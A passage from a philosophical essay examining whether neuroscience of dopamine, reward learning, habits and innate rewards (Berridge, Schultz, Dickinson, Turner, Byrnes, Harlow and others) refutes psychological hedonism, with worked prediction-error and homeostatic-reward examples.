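Holton and Berridge hold that an addict's craving is an intrinsic desire for the drug. In their view, the dopamine system creates this desire without relying on any belief that the drug will be pleasant or good. If they are right, psychological hedonism is false.

A hedonist could deny that "wanting" is desire in the ordinary sense. Berridge distinguishes it from "cognitive desires", which he thinks it usually strengthens but sometimes opposes. Holton, a philosopher, prefers to drop the quotation marks, but he and Berridge agree that people who want something in this sense often don't know that they want it or don't judge it worth having. The father, by contrast, knows that he wants his daughter to recover and endorses that desire, which doesn't come and go with the sight of her photograph. Experiments on "wanting" therefore provide little evidence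 about whether he ultimately wants only his own relief.

But it would be odd to deny that addicts desire their drugs. A craving can guide months of planning, and people who can't inject a drug will snort it instead, so they seem to want the drug itself and not just a familiar routine. A hedonist who says cravings aren't desires also gives up the claim that pleasure and pain motivate everything people do, which made hedonism interesting.

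The more serious difficulty is that hedonism is a claim about expected pleasure. Someone who orders a disappointing dessert wanted it without liking it, but he expected to like it, so his case doesn't refute hedonism. A counterexample would be someone who wants a thing while expecting no pleasure from it. Holton and Berridge write that addicts need not expect any. But when Garson asked Berridge about this, there turned out to be no well-documented cases of a person strongly desiring something while believing it would bring no pleasure at all. The 2024 review suggests only that "wanting" something one doesn't like at all may be possible in "a few extreme cases" of addiction.

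Garson is right that a case in which someone wants something without expecting any pleasure from it would be more decisive. A desire could accompany an expectation of pleasure without depending on it, but this is hard to show. When a patient starts taking a new drug and suddenly longs to gamble, he is unlikely to have just discovered how enjoyable gambling is. However, a hedonist can say that the drug has strengthened his desire for the pleasure of gambling, since dopamine could change how strong a desire is without changing what it is for. This reply would not work if the patient expected no pleasure at all.

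Even then, an addict might expect relief from the craving, and hedonists count relief along with pleasure. That expectation could explain why he gives in but, as Hutcheson argued against Clarke, it can't explain why he wanted the drug in the first place.

Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, argues that Berridge's case against hedonism fails on its own but succeeds when combined with some philosophical principles. One principle that would help is that a state is an intrinsic desire for a thing if it moves someone to pursue that thing in flexible ways and does not depend on any belief about what the thing will lead to. By this standard, the rats that climbed over a block to reach the shock rod seem to have intrinsically desired something painful. But psychological hedonism is about people, so the case against it would still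 have to apply the principle to a human craving that did not depend on expected pleasure or relief.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects that wanting and liking normally go together, and that the cases in which they separate often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a reasonable warning against treating the shock rats as a model of everyday desire. But these cases still count against the claim that nobody can desire anything except pleasure, because a desire caused by a drug or a disease is still a desire. And, as with James's ocean liner, the normal connection between wanting and liking doesn't show what people desire.

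Reinforcement hedonism is about why desires last, so it faces a different test. Garson thinks it can accommodate the patients who crave L-dopa if they enjoy imagining the next dose. It would be harder to defend if brain stimulation could create a lasting desire for something that was never pleasant, even in imagination. The shock rats come close to this, but most of their attraction to the rod disappeared as soon as the laser was off.

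## How reward changes what we want

Unlike the shock rats' attraction to the rod, ordinary desires tend to last, and many come from experience. A child who hates olives may crave them at thirty, and someone who wanted a promotion for years may lose interest in it within a month of getting it. Researchers have a fairly precise theory of how reward could produce such changes, although they now disagree about dopamine's role.

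### The prediction-error rule

A learner that estimates values can correct them with this rule:

$$\text{error} = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{next value} - \text{current value}.$$

The learner raises its estimate when things turn out better than the estimate implied (a positive error) and lowers it when they turn out worse (a negative error). The learning rate is the fraction of the error that the learner adds to its estimate each time.

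Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times, and that juice worth 1 always follows it. Nothing of value comes after the juice, so the next value is 0. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). On the first trial the light has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises by half of this, to 0.5. On the second trial the juice is less surprising, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75.

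| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The light also produces an error because the animal was expecting nothing just before it came on. As the animal learns, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice failed to arrive on the fourth trial, the error at that moment would be 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the light would lose half its value.

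Once the light has value, it can partly serve as a reward itself. An animal may learn to press a lever just to switch it on, even though the light doesn't quench thirst.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) points out that many dopamine neurons behave much like the errors in this table. In one of the experiments it summarizes, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come. Juice that arrived half a second early or late brought the burst back.

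Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways, and they responded to a morsel of apple much as they did to juice. So the signal indicates that something has gone better than expected, but not what. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain presumably keep track of what the reward was. Because the dopamine signal is much the same for apple and juice, it can't by itself explain why a monkey wants one and not the other.

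These recordings show only a correlation, but researchers have since found that changing the signal changes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats and got the animals to learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because another cue already predicted the reward. Other groups found that briefly silencing these neurons has the effect of a negative prediction error.

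### The dispute over what dopamine teaches

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they also report heated debate in the field, and think researchers may soon have to substantially improve the prediction-error theory of dopamine or abandon it.

The most direct challenge comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn about rewards largely by looking backwards. When a mouse gets sugar water, it doesn't compare the drink with a forecast. It works out which events have come before sugar water more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The mouse can then turn what it has learned into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

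$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}.$$

For example, if a tone has come before every reward, but there have been twice as many tones as rewards, then a reward follows half of the tones.

The two theories often make the same predictions, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where they differ. They gave mice that had never been in an experiment drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, on average 12 seconds apart. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the dopamine response should be largest for the first drops and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they seem to have found out quickly that the sugar was good.

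In another test, the mice learned that a tone came before sugar water, and then the sugar water stopped. They soon stopped licking at the tone, but the tone kept triggering dopamine long afterwards. On the standard theory, the licking and the dopamine response should have faded together.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) adds a further problem, which is that mice learn much more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In the example of the light, each drink removed half of the remaining error no matter how long the animal had waited since the last one. But mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute needed 94 pairings to learn the connection, while those with ten minutes between trials needed about nine, so both groups took roughly the same total time. When sugar water followed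 only half of the tones, so that rewards came half as often, mice learned from about half as many rewards.

The backward-looking theory predicts this pattern, at least for moderate intervals. With an hour between trials, however, mice needed 3.6 pairings, not the 1.3 that the pattern implied. Defenders of prediction errors could make the learning rate depend on the time between rewards, but Burke and colleagues object that nothing else in the prediction-error theory justifies this change.

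Some recent evidence favours looking forwards rather than backwards. Qian and colleagues weakened the connection between a cue and a reward by adding extra rewards, and found that it weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue announced them. This makes sense if animals look forwards, since unannounced rewards lead them to expect rewards all the time, so the original cue adds less. An animal looking backwards would find that the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case some cue still came before every announced reward. This extra assumption may be true, but it needs its own test. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports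 that dopamine in monkeys reflected the size of the coming reward at 17 of 37 recording sites.

Other researchers accept that dopamine signals prediction errors but deny that these errors are always about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which cues. The rats learned these associations whether or not the events were rewards, and the cues themselves did not become valuable.

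Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region towards the back of the brain's main target for dopamine. Mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to choose a port on the left or right to get a reward. Dopamine in this region rose when the mice moved, and rose less as they learned to link each sound with a direction. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, dopamine rose more during the same movement. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to the dopamine response.

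Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that this signal is an "action prediction error", the difference between what the animal does and what it could have predicted it would do. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal does repeatedly. When the researchers artificially boosted the signal as mice made their choices, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat those choices when they heard the same sounds. Yet they neither preferred nor avoided places where they received the stimulation.

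### What the dispute means for desire

If dopamine carries only reward prediction errors, then much of learning consists of storing estimates of reward. This is the best scientific support for the view that our wants are habits of seeking reward. The support is weaker if dopamine also helps animals learn what causes what, or strengthens actions just because they are familiar. Anyone who defines desire by its role in reward-based learning would have to say which of these signals matters.

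Reinforcement hedonism depends instead on whether pleasure helps strengthen desires. Garson thinks the evidence about dopamine leaves this open. The "liking" reactions suggest that dopamine doesn't cause pleasure, but that doesn't help his view, because if dopamine can strengthen a desire without pleasure contributing, then pleasure isn't what sustains every desire.

A reinforcement hedonist could answer that pleasure is part of what triggers the dopamine signal. Most of these experiments can't show whether it is, because they measured dopamine and behaviour rather than enjoyment. But the hedonist can't simply call the signal "pleasure" on the grounds that it strengthens desires. That would make Garson's view true by definition, and he accepts that this worry has some merit.

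The dispute matters much less for claims about the objects of desire. A mouse may still want sugar whether it learns by forecasting the sugar or by tracing the sugar's causes. None of the rival theories implies that the mouse wants dopamine or a small prediction error.

### Habits and goal-directed action

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food, or only because it has pressed so often in that place. Watching it press won't settle which. Psychologists therefore use a test called outcome devaluation, which has three stages:

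1. The rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters spoil the food for the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating.
3. They give the lever back and count how often the rat presses it. No food arrives at this stage, because otherwise the rat could learn from scratch that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

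If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less. Moderately trained rats usually do, and psychologists call their behaviour goal-directed. After much longer training, rats often press about as much as before, even though they may not eat the food when offered it. Their pressing has become a habit, which the situation triggers regardless of what the food is now worth to them. The psychologist Guthrie's absent-minded cigarette was probably such a habit.

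Action prediction errors would explain why habits don't depend on their outcomes, because they strengthen the link between a situation and an action without storing what the action leads to. But they can't explain how a useful habit begins. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task because it kept choosing left and right at random. A learner with reward prediction errors did master it, and one with both kinds of error learned fastest. Similarly, interfering with the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, but it altered their choices more and more once they were getting over 65% of trials right. The action seems to start as a way to get a reward and later stop depending on one.

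This makes "habits of reward-seeking" a confusing description of desire. A habit in the psychologists' sense isn't aimed at anything, since it would continue if the reward became worthless. Suppose the father gives his daughter a tablet at eight every evening, and the doctor tells him that she no longer needs it. He stops, because he gave it to her for her health. If he finds himself reaching for the bottle at eight the next day, that is a habit, and it would be a mistake to infer that he still wants her to take the tablet.

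However, the test doesn't separate intrinsic desires from instrumental ones. The father's evening routine is goal-directed, but he wants her to have the tablet only as a means. When a rat stops pressing for spoiled food, we can infer that it had been pressing to get the food, but not whether it wanted the food for its own sake or for the pleasure of eating it.

### How feelings change the worth of a goal

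Outcome devaluation also raises the question of how a rat finds out that a food is no longer worth having. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine think that it often has to learn this by tasting the food again, a process they call incentive learning. Garson describes one version of the experiment:

1. A rat drinks sugar water and enjoys it, so sugar water becomes one of its goals.
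2. Some hours later, the experimenters make the rat feel sick. Its body now links the taste of sugar water with nausea, but the rat doesn't know this.
3. When it next has the chance, the rat goes after sugar water just as before.
4. It drinks some and feels sick at once.
5. Sugar water quickly stops being one of its goals.

Dickinson is most interested in the third step. The rat has already learned to associate the drink with nausea, and will feel ill at the first sip, but its goal has not changed. He explains this by supposing that animals like rats and humans have two psychologies. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and mostly tracks what the body needs. The other represents goals and how to achieve them. It is far more flexible, but it can also give the animal goals that are bad for its body, such as drinking something that will make it ill.

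On this account, feelings keep the two consistent with each other. Dickinson and Balleine call conscious pleasure and displeasure a "motivational interface" between them. The nausea comes from the reflexive side. When the rat feels it while drinking, the value it represents sugar water as having falls, and the rat then acts on the new value. Pleasant feelings can raise the value of a goal in the same way. Throughout, the rat's goal is sugar water, not the feelings that change its value.

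The third step also makes devaluation tests easy to misread. A rat that keeps working for sugar water after being ill may seem to be acting from habit when it is pursuing a goal whose value is out of date. To tell the difference, experimenters need to let the rat taste the sugar water again before they test it.

Motivation can change without a new taste. The rats that suddenly needed salt went straight to the salt lever before they had tasted any salt in their new condition. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes the "wanting" that cues trigger from desires that involve an explicit goal, and the two may well update differently. Dopamine can also adjust quickly. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016),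 rats ate their fill of one of two foods and then chose between them. Dopamine release fell for the food they had just eaten and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. But these rats had eaten the food until they were full, so they had already had the chance to discover that they no longer enjoyed it.

Traditional hedonists can also explain all five steps of the sugar-water experiment. They can say that the rat wanted sugar water only because it expected to enjoy it, and that it kept this expectation after the illness because it did not know the drink was to blame. Then it took a sip, felt sick, stopped expecting pleasure and stopped wanting the drink.

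For rats, Dickinson's explanation has the advantage of requiring only a feeling and its effect on the goal, whereas the hedonist must suppose that a rat has beliefs about its own future feelings. But people certainly have such beliefs. If someone vomits after a plate of oysters and can't face them a month later, the nausea may have directly reduced how much he values oysters, or he may simply expect them to disgust him. Even if he knows that a stomach bug made him ill, we can't tell which explanation is right, because he may still expect disgust, and he will probably be right.

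The difficulty is worse when a feeling carries information about somebody else. Suppose the father wanted his daughter to be a concert pianist. One day he finds her in tears before a competition, feels dreadful, and no longer wants it. Perhaps the feeling made him value the goal less, as the nausea did for the rat. Perhaps he now expects her career to make him miserable. Or perhaps he has just learned that it makes *her* miserable, which he never wanted.

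Garson uses Dickinson's theory to support reinforcement hedonism, but concedes that the experiments don't favour it over traditional hedonism. He argues that if the theory supports at least one of the two, and we have other reasons to reject traditional hedonism, then the theory supports reinforcement hedonism. Even if this argument works, the sugar water experiment shows that a feeling can change the worth of a goal, but not that only feelings can.

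## Which rewards are innate, and which are set by our goals?

Learning from reward has to start with something that is already rewarding. In the example of the light and the juice, the light gained its value because the juice that followed it was already rewarding. Sweetness, warmth and relief from pain probably reward a newborn before it has learned anything.

This doesn't mean that the newborn desires them. For a reward to be innate, the brain only has to respond to a stimulus with a signal that strengthens whatever came before. A desire is for a state of affairs, which the person must be able to represent. A cold baby can find warmth rewarding before it has any idea of warmth. But the father wants his daughter to recover from an illness, and nobody is born with the idea of an illness or of a daughter. He may have learned to want this from simpler rewards, or perhaps genes can give people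 desires about things they haven't yet learned about.

### Can genes specify what we want?

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks genes can almost never tie rewards directly to concepts we learn. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but the engineers can't know in advance which parts of the network will encode it. So they can't write code beforehand that finds the concept and rewards the AI for each tree it believes exists.

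Turner argues that genes can't specify a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death, because people learn the concept of death, probably in the cortex, and its location and encoding there will differ from person to person. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. Genes can, however, wire circuits to the senses, because signals from the eyes always arrive along the same nerves. They could therefore specify a detector for cute faces that triggers reward.

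Turner points out that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so learned concepts may not end up in roughly the same place in everyone. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, who still care about others. Turner first put the probability that genes have access to several mental events of this kind at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

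One might object that this argument would also rule out inherited spines, since genes can't detect a finished spine either. The comparison isn't exact, because a spine grows from chemical signals inside the embryo, while a child's concept of family depends on what the child happens to see and hear. Still, it shows that genes can reliably shape something without locating the finished product, as long as they control the early steps.

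Several replies to Turner's post describe how this might work. One possibility is that a crude innate detector trains a more precise learned one. A newly hatched chick might have a circuit that responds to any large thing that moves and stays nearby. This is nearly always its mother, so the chick learns what she looks like and then follows only her. Chicks can also imprint on a human or a glider, as we would expect if they learn this way. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, a 2016 review, suggests that simple detectors for faces and hands could similarly guide a child towards more complex social concepts.

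Genes could also work through attention. Psychologists used to think that people were born afraid of snakes and spiders. According to one of the replies, more recent research suggests that our visual system gives extra attention to their shapes, which makes us more likely to learn to fear them. In that case, neither the fear of snakes nor the desire to avoid them is innate.

Another reply is based on states of the body. Animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict their responses. The thought of a stranger with a weapon then sets off an old fear response, even though no gene encodes the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes any access to abstract concepts. The request is fair, because people's hearts would also race at the thought of an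 armed stranger if they had simply learned that armed strangers are dangerous.

Turner replies to the imprinting example that chicks respond to what they can see, so imprinting doesn't require genes to specify a learned concept. Both sides accept that genes can make certain sights and sensations rewarding and that people learn the rest. They disagree about how much people can learn to value from crude innate detectors. A detector for mothers is easy to imagine, but Turner doubts that anyone has described one that would reliably lead people to care about being cheated.

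### How a fixed circuit could train a learned concept

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed the most detailed of these accounts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and learns from scratch, and a "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely specify. The steering subsystem has its own simple senses and supplies the innate rewards. The Asterisk magazine article *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses this division to suggest why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

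Byrnes illustrates the account with a fear of spiders:

1. A brainstem circuit detects something small and skittering, and makes the person jittery.
2. The same circuit pulls her attention to what she is looking at. Without this step, someone who had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift might learn to feel jittery about Taylor Swift.
3. Another part of the brain, which Byrnes calls a "short-term predictor", receives both her current thoughts and the alarm. It adjusts its connections until it can predict the alarm from the thoughts.
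4. Later, a friend tells her that there is a spider behind her. The predictor responds to the thought, and she feels jittery although she has seen nothing.

Genes supply the detector and the wiring without having to locate the concept "spider". There is good evidence for such built-in visual alarms. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Overcomes Instinctive Fear and Adapts to New Threats* describes work by Mederos and colleagues on animals that instinctively flee from certain visual threats. The animals can learn to stop fleeing, so an innate reaction need not be permanent.

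Byrnes argues that the thought of a spider must itself be unpleasant. If only the sight of one were punishing, a person would soon learn to solve the problem by closing her eyes. Good news may work in a similar way. The father's brain may have innate detectors for faces and voices, and years with his daughter may have trained predictors that respond when he thinks of her. A phone call from a hospital abroad could then be rewarding even though he neither sees nor hears her.

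### Sexual desire before experience

Some people go much further than Turner and claim that we learn all our desires through association with pleasure or pain. On this view, a child comes to crave A grades because praise and treats follow them, and adults come to want love and respect in the same way. The usual argument is that genes don't have room to encode desires, since human DNA has about three billion base pairs while the brain has trillions of connections. This shows only that genes can't specify every connection separately, and specifying a few important circuits would take far less information.

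Sexual desire is a good test because it usually appears before sexual experience. *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward* (Bayless, Davis and colleagues, 2023) identifies a circuit in male mice that forms during development and is necessary and sufficient for mating. Activating neurons in it makes even sexually satiated males mate, and males will work to activate these neurons themselves. According to HealthDay's *A single brain circuit might be responsible for male sexual drive*, the researchers used virgin males that had not seen a female since weaning, at about three weeks old. These males could not have learned to pursue mating from the pleasure of earlier matings.

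Experience still shapes mating behaviour a good deal. *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals* reports that sexually inexperienced female mice prefer male scents if they can touch the bedding or urine that carries them. They prefer airborne male odours only after repeated direct contact with the source. This looks like an innate reward giving value to a cue that predicts it. The review *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* adds that losing the sense of smell disrupts mating less in sexually experienced males.

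The evidence about people is less direct. Herdt and McClintock's *The Magical Age of 10* suggests that stable sexual attraction begins at about ten, after the adrenal glands mature but before the testes or ovaries do. If so, it would be an innate response that arrives late. A comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022) points out that innate rewards can change with age through development, without learning. But ten-year-olds have also seen many films and heard a lot of playground gossip, so the timing can't show whether the attraction is innate or learned.

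The mice refute the claim that all wanting comes from past pleasure, but they don't show that a virgin mouse desires to mate, if desiring to mate means representing mating and aiming at it. A smell may attract the mouse, and each thing it does may then trigger the next. Likewise, a teenager may long to be near a classmate well before having a clear idea of what for.

### Comfort, puzzles and helpers

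In the 1950s many psychologists believed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow tested this in *The Nature of Love* (1958) by raising eight newborn monkeys with two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The wire mother fed four of the monkeys, and the cloth mother fed the other four. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. The monkeys fed by the wire mother went to her for milk and then left.

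If the monkeys had learned to value a mother only through food, the group that fed from the wire mother should have preferred her, but they did not. So soft contact seems to be rewarding in itself. The monkeys did not need an innate desire for a mother, though, since a block covered in towelling was good enough. Schroeder's account of how a baby comes to want its mother's presence therefore needs to add soft contact to its starting rewards of a full stomach and a dry bottom, but it is otherwise consistent with these results.

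Harlow had earlier found that monkeys would take apart mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps for no reward. They kept at it day after day and got better, and introducing food made them worse. In 1953 his student Robert Butler showed that monkeys in a closed box would learn which of two coloured doors to push just for a look at the room outside. The monkeys' interest is hard to explain by supposing that exploring had once led them to food. Under the prediction-error rule, a learned value should shrink if reward never follows, and their interest lasted much longer than that would suggest.

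Exactly what makes exploration rewarding is less clear. If it were novelty or surprise, a learner could watch television static indefinitely, since static never repeats itself. Some researchers therefore propose that the reward is learning progress, or how much one's errors have recently fallen. Suppose someone guesses at three card games. Her accuracy has risen from 50% to 70% in the first, stays at 100% in the second, and stays at 50% in the third because the cards are random. Only the first game gives her learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among four learning tasks, one of which was impossible to learn. People's choices depended partly on how well they were doing and partly on how fast they were improving.

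The participants were adults who had been through school, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward is innate. It also doesn't show that curious people want learning progress. For example, someone kept awake by an unsolved murder in a detective novel wants to know who did it.

The evidence for innate moral preferences is weaker. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a puppet struggling to climb a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. When the infants could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, with usable data from 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some saw the puppet, and others saw a lifeless object pushed up or down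 the hill. Of those who saw the puppet, 49% chose the helper, and of those who saw the object, 56% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither result differed significantly from chance.

This is strong evidence against the original result, at least for this display and these ages. Infants might still prefer helpers in richer situations, or start to when they are older, but the hill experiment is not proof that we are born wanting others to be kind.

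### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Even if infants have no such preference, they might be born with rewards that later lead them to care about others. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) suggests that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces two such rewards. The first, "sympathy reward", is positive when a friend seems happy and negative when a friend seems to be suffering. The second, "approval reward", arises when the friend's feelings are about oneself, and makes it pleasant to be liked and painful to be despised. With enemies the signs reverse, so their suffering becomes rewarding.

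Nobody has found this hypothesized circuit. Byrnes describes the basic detectors and predictors as "rock-solid", but considers the account of particular social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. That account requires the brain to detect when we are thinking about another person, and then to interpret a brief echo of that person's feelings as theirs rather than ours. Byrnes suggests looking for the neurons responsible by starting from the brain's innate face detector and following its connections.

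Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* presents the main argument that approval is an innate reward. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. Byrnes would also be more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more to help him. These examples are suggestive but not decisive. Admiration from famous people might please us because of what we have learned about fame, just as a light that used to precede juice can please a monkey even when no juice follows.

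If a friend's suffering punishes us, as the proposal holds, we can stop the punishment by helping or by looking away, and looking away is often easier. Byrnes accepts this and says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Byrnes suggests they do so partly because they enjoy imagining how admirable they would look. According to Byrnes's *Reward Function Design*, someone might get small doses of approval reward this way 10,000 times a day, and this is what we call pride.

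Batson also found that students with high empathy were just as pleased when chance spared a victim as when they helped. This is hard to explain if they were after imagined approval, as an egoist could say of the students who offered to take Elaine's shocks. It is easier to explain if they had learned from reward to care about the victim. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that seems good "as an end in itself" because it was active just before a reward. On this account, a person could learn from sympathy reward to want others to be well, without pursuing the reward.

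### Rewards that depend on need

Even the simplest innate rewards aren't fixed. Water is delightful after a long run and slightly unpleasant after three glasses, and the rats that suddenly lacked salt "liked" a taste that had always disgusted them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by defining reward in terms of bodily need. The body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as water or temperature. The further it is from its set points, the greater its "drive", and the reward of an outcome is how much it reduces the drive:

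$$r = D(\text{state before}) - D(\text{state after}).$$

In a simple case, $D$ is the square of the distance from a single set point. Suppose the set point for water is 10 and a drink adds 3.

| Water before | Water after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same drink is very rewarding, mildly rewarding or unpleasant, depending on how much the animal needs it.

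Under this formula, an animal also can't gain by making itself thirsty on purpose, even though thirst makes water more rewarding. Going from 10 down to 7 gives a reward of −9, and drinking its way back gives +9, so the total is zero. If later rewards count for less, the total is negative. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with such discounting, an animal that maximizes its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. The theory explains why a reward-seeking animal would stay healthy, which a theory that simply lists the rewards can't do.

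Food takes a while to reach the blood, so the model assumes that the brain estimates its effect from taste. An artificial sweetener could therefore be rewarding without meeting any need. The set point is part of how reward works, and the animal doesn't have to want to reach it. For example, a thirsty man can want a drink without knowing about his body's water balance.

### When a goal creates reward

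In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield point out that most models of learning assume a reward function without explaining where it comes from. A computer game provides a score and an experimenter provides juice, but animals otherwise get no external measure of how much a situation is worth. Juechems and Summerfield suggest extending the idea of a set point from bodily needs to goals in general. People keep track of where they are and where they want to be on many dimensions, and an outcome is valuable to the extent that it closes the gap.

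This would explain how something can become rewarding overnight. Suppose a doctor tells the father that his daughter can come home once her blood count reaches 100. He has never cared about blood counts, but the next morning a reading of 96 thrills him. The number rewards him because of a goal he already has and a belief about what the number means, even though it has never been paired with anything pleasant.

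In *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes*, McDougle and colleagues (2022) tested whether a goal can make a meaningless outcome rewarding. People in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which of several options to choose. In one condition, a good choice earned points. In the other, the outcome was one of two abstract images that the participants had never seen, and the researchers told them in advance which image was the goal. The images changed from trial to trial, so no image had time to gain value from what followed it.

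People learned from the images as well as from the points. When the goal image appeared, brain areas that receive input from dopamine neurons responded much as they do to reward. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps us keep a goal in mind, seemed to help shape that response. The study measured blood flow, not dopamine, and a reward-like response need not be pleasant. But the result is hard to explain if people can learn only from innate rewards and things that have preceded them.

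In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) looked for the same effect in ordinary learning for money or points. They note that winning a dollar feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. Similarly, in learning experiments, people who have learned about options in separate pairs may later prefer the better option from a poor pair to the worse option from a good pair, even when the second pays more.

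The usual explanation is that the brain rescales each outcome to fit the range of outcomes on offer. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people set themselves the goal of getting the best available outcome, and that reaching it adds a reward of its own:

$$r = \omega \times \text{goal reached} + (1-\omega) \times \text{payment}.$$

"Goal reached" is 1 or 0, and $\omega$ is the weight a person gives to it. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.5 and a ten-dollar payment counts as 1. A dollar is then worth 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 when the alternative was nothing, but only 0.05 when the alternative was ten dollars. Across seven studies, including a new preregistered experiment and its replication, this model explained people's choices at least as well as rescaling did. This result is weaker evidence than the scanner experiment, because the researchers inferred the goal from people's choices instead of setting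 it.

### Which comes first, reward or desire?

In McDougle's experiment, the participants adopted the goal first, and the image rewarded them only because they had adopted it. Joseph Butler used the stone to make the same point about pleasure. The common picture has the opposite order, in which something rewards us and we come to want it as a result. This may be how the father came to love his daughter.

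Sober's objection to Butler applies here. The participants presumably aimed for the images because they wanted to do well in the experiment, please the researchers or get paid. These desires may well have come from earlier rewards, and those rewards from innate ones such as approval. So the experiment doesn't show that any desire arises without a history of reward, or that people wanted the images for their own sake, which they almost certainly didn't.

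If goals can produce reward, this undermines the view that rewards are a fixed list and desires are estimates of how to get the things on it. The reward a person gets would depend partly on what he already wants, and he could learn new desires from it. A woman might take up running to lose weight, aim to finish ten kilometres, feel elated when she does, and end up loving running. Innate rewards may have started the process, but a list of them would tell us very little about what she now wants. This also matters for Butlin's suggestion that people have innate reward functions, because someone who knew only those functions couldn't predict that a blood count of 96 would make a man cry with relief.

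## Does a desire learned through reward aim at reward?

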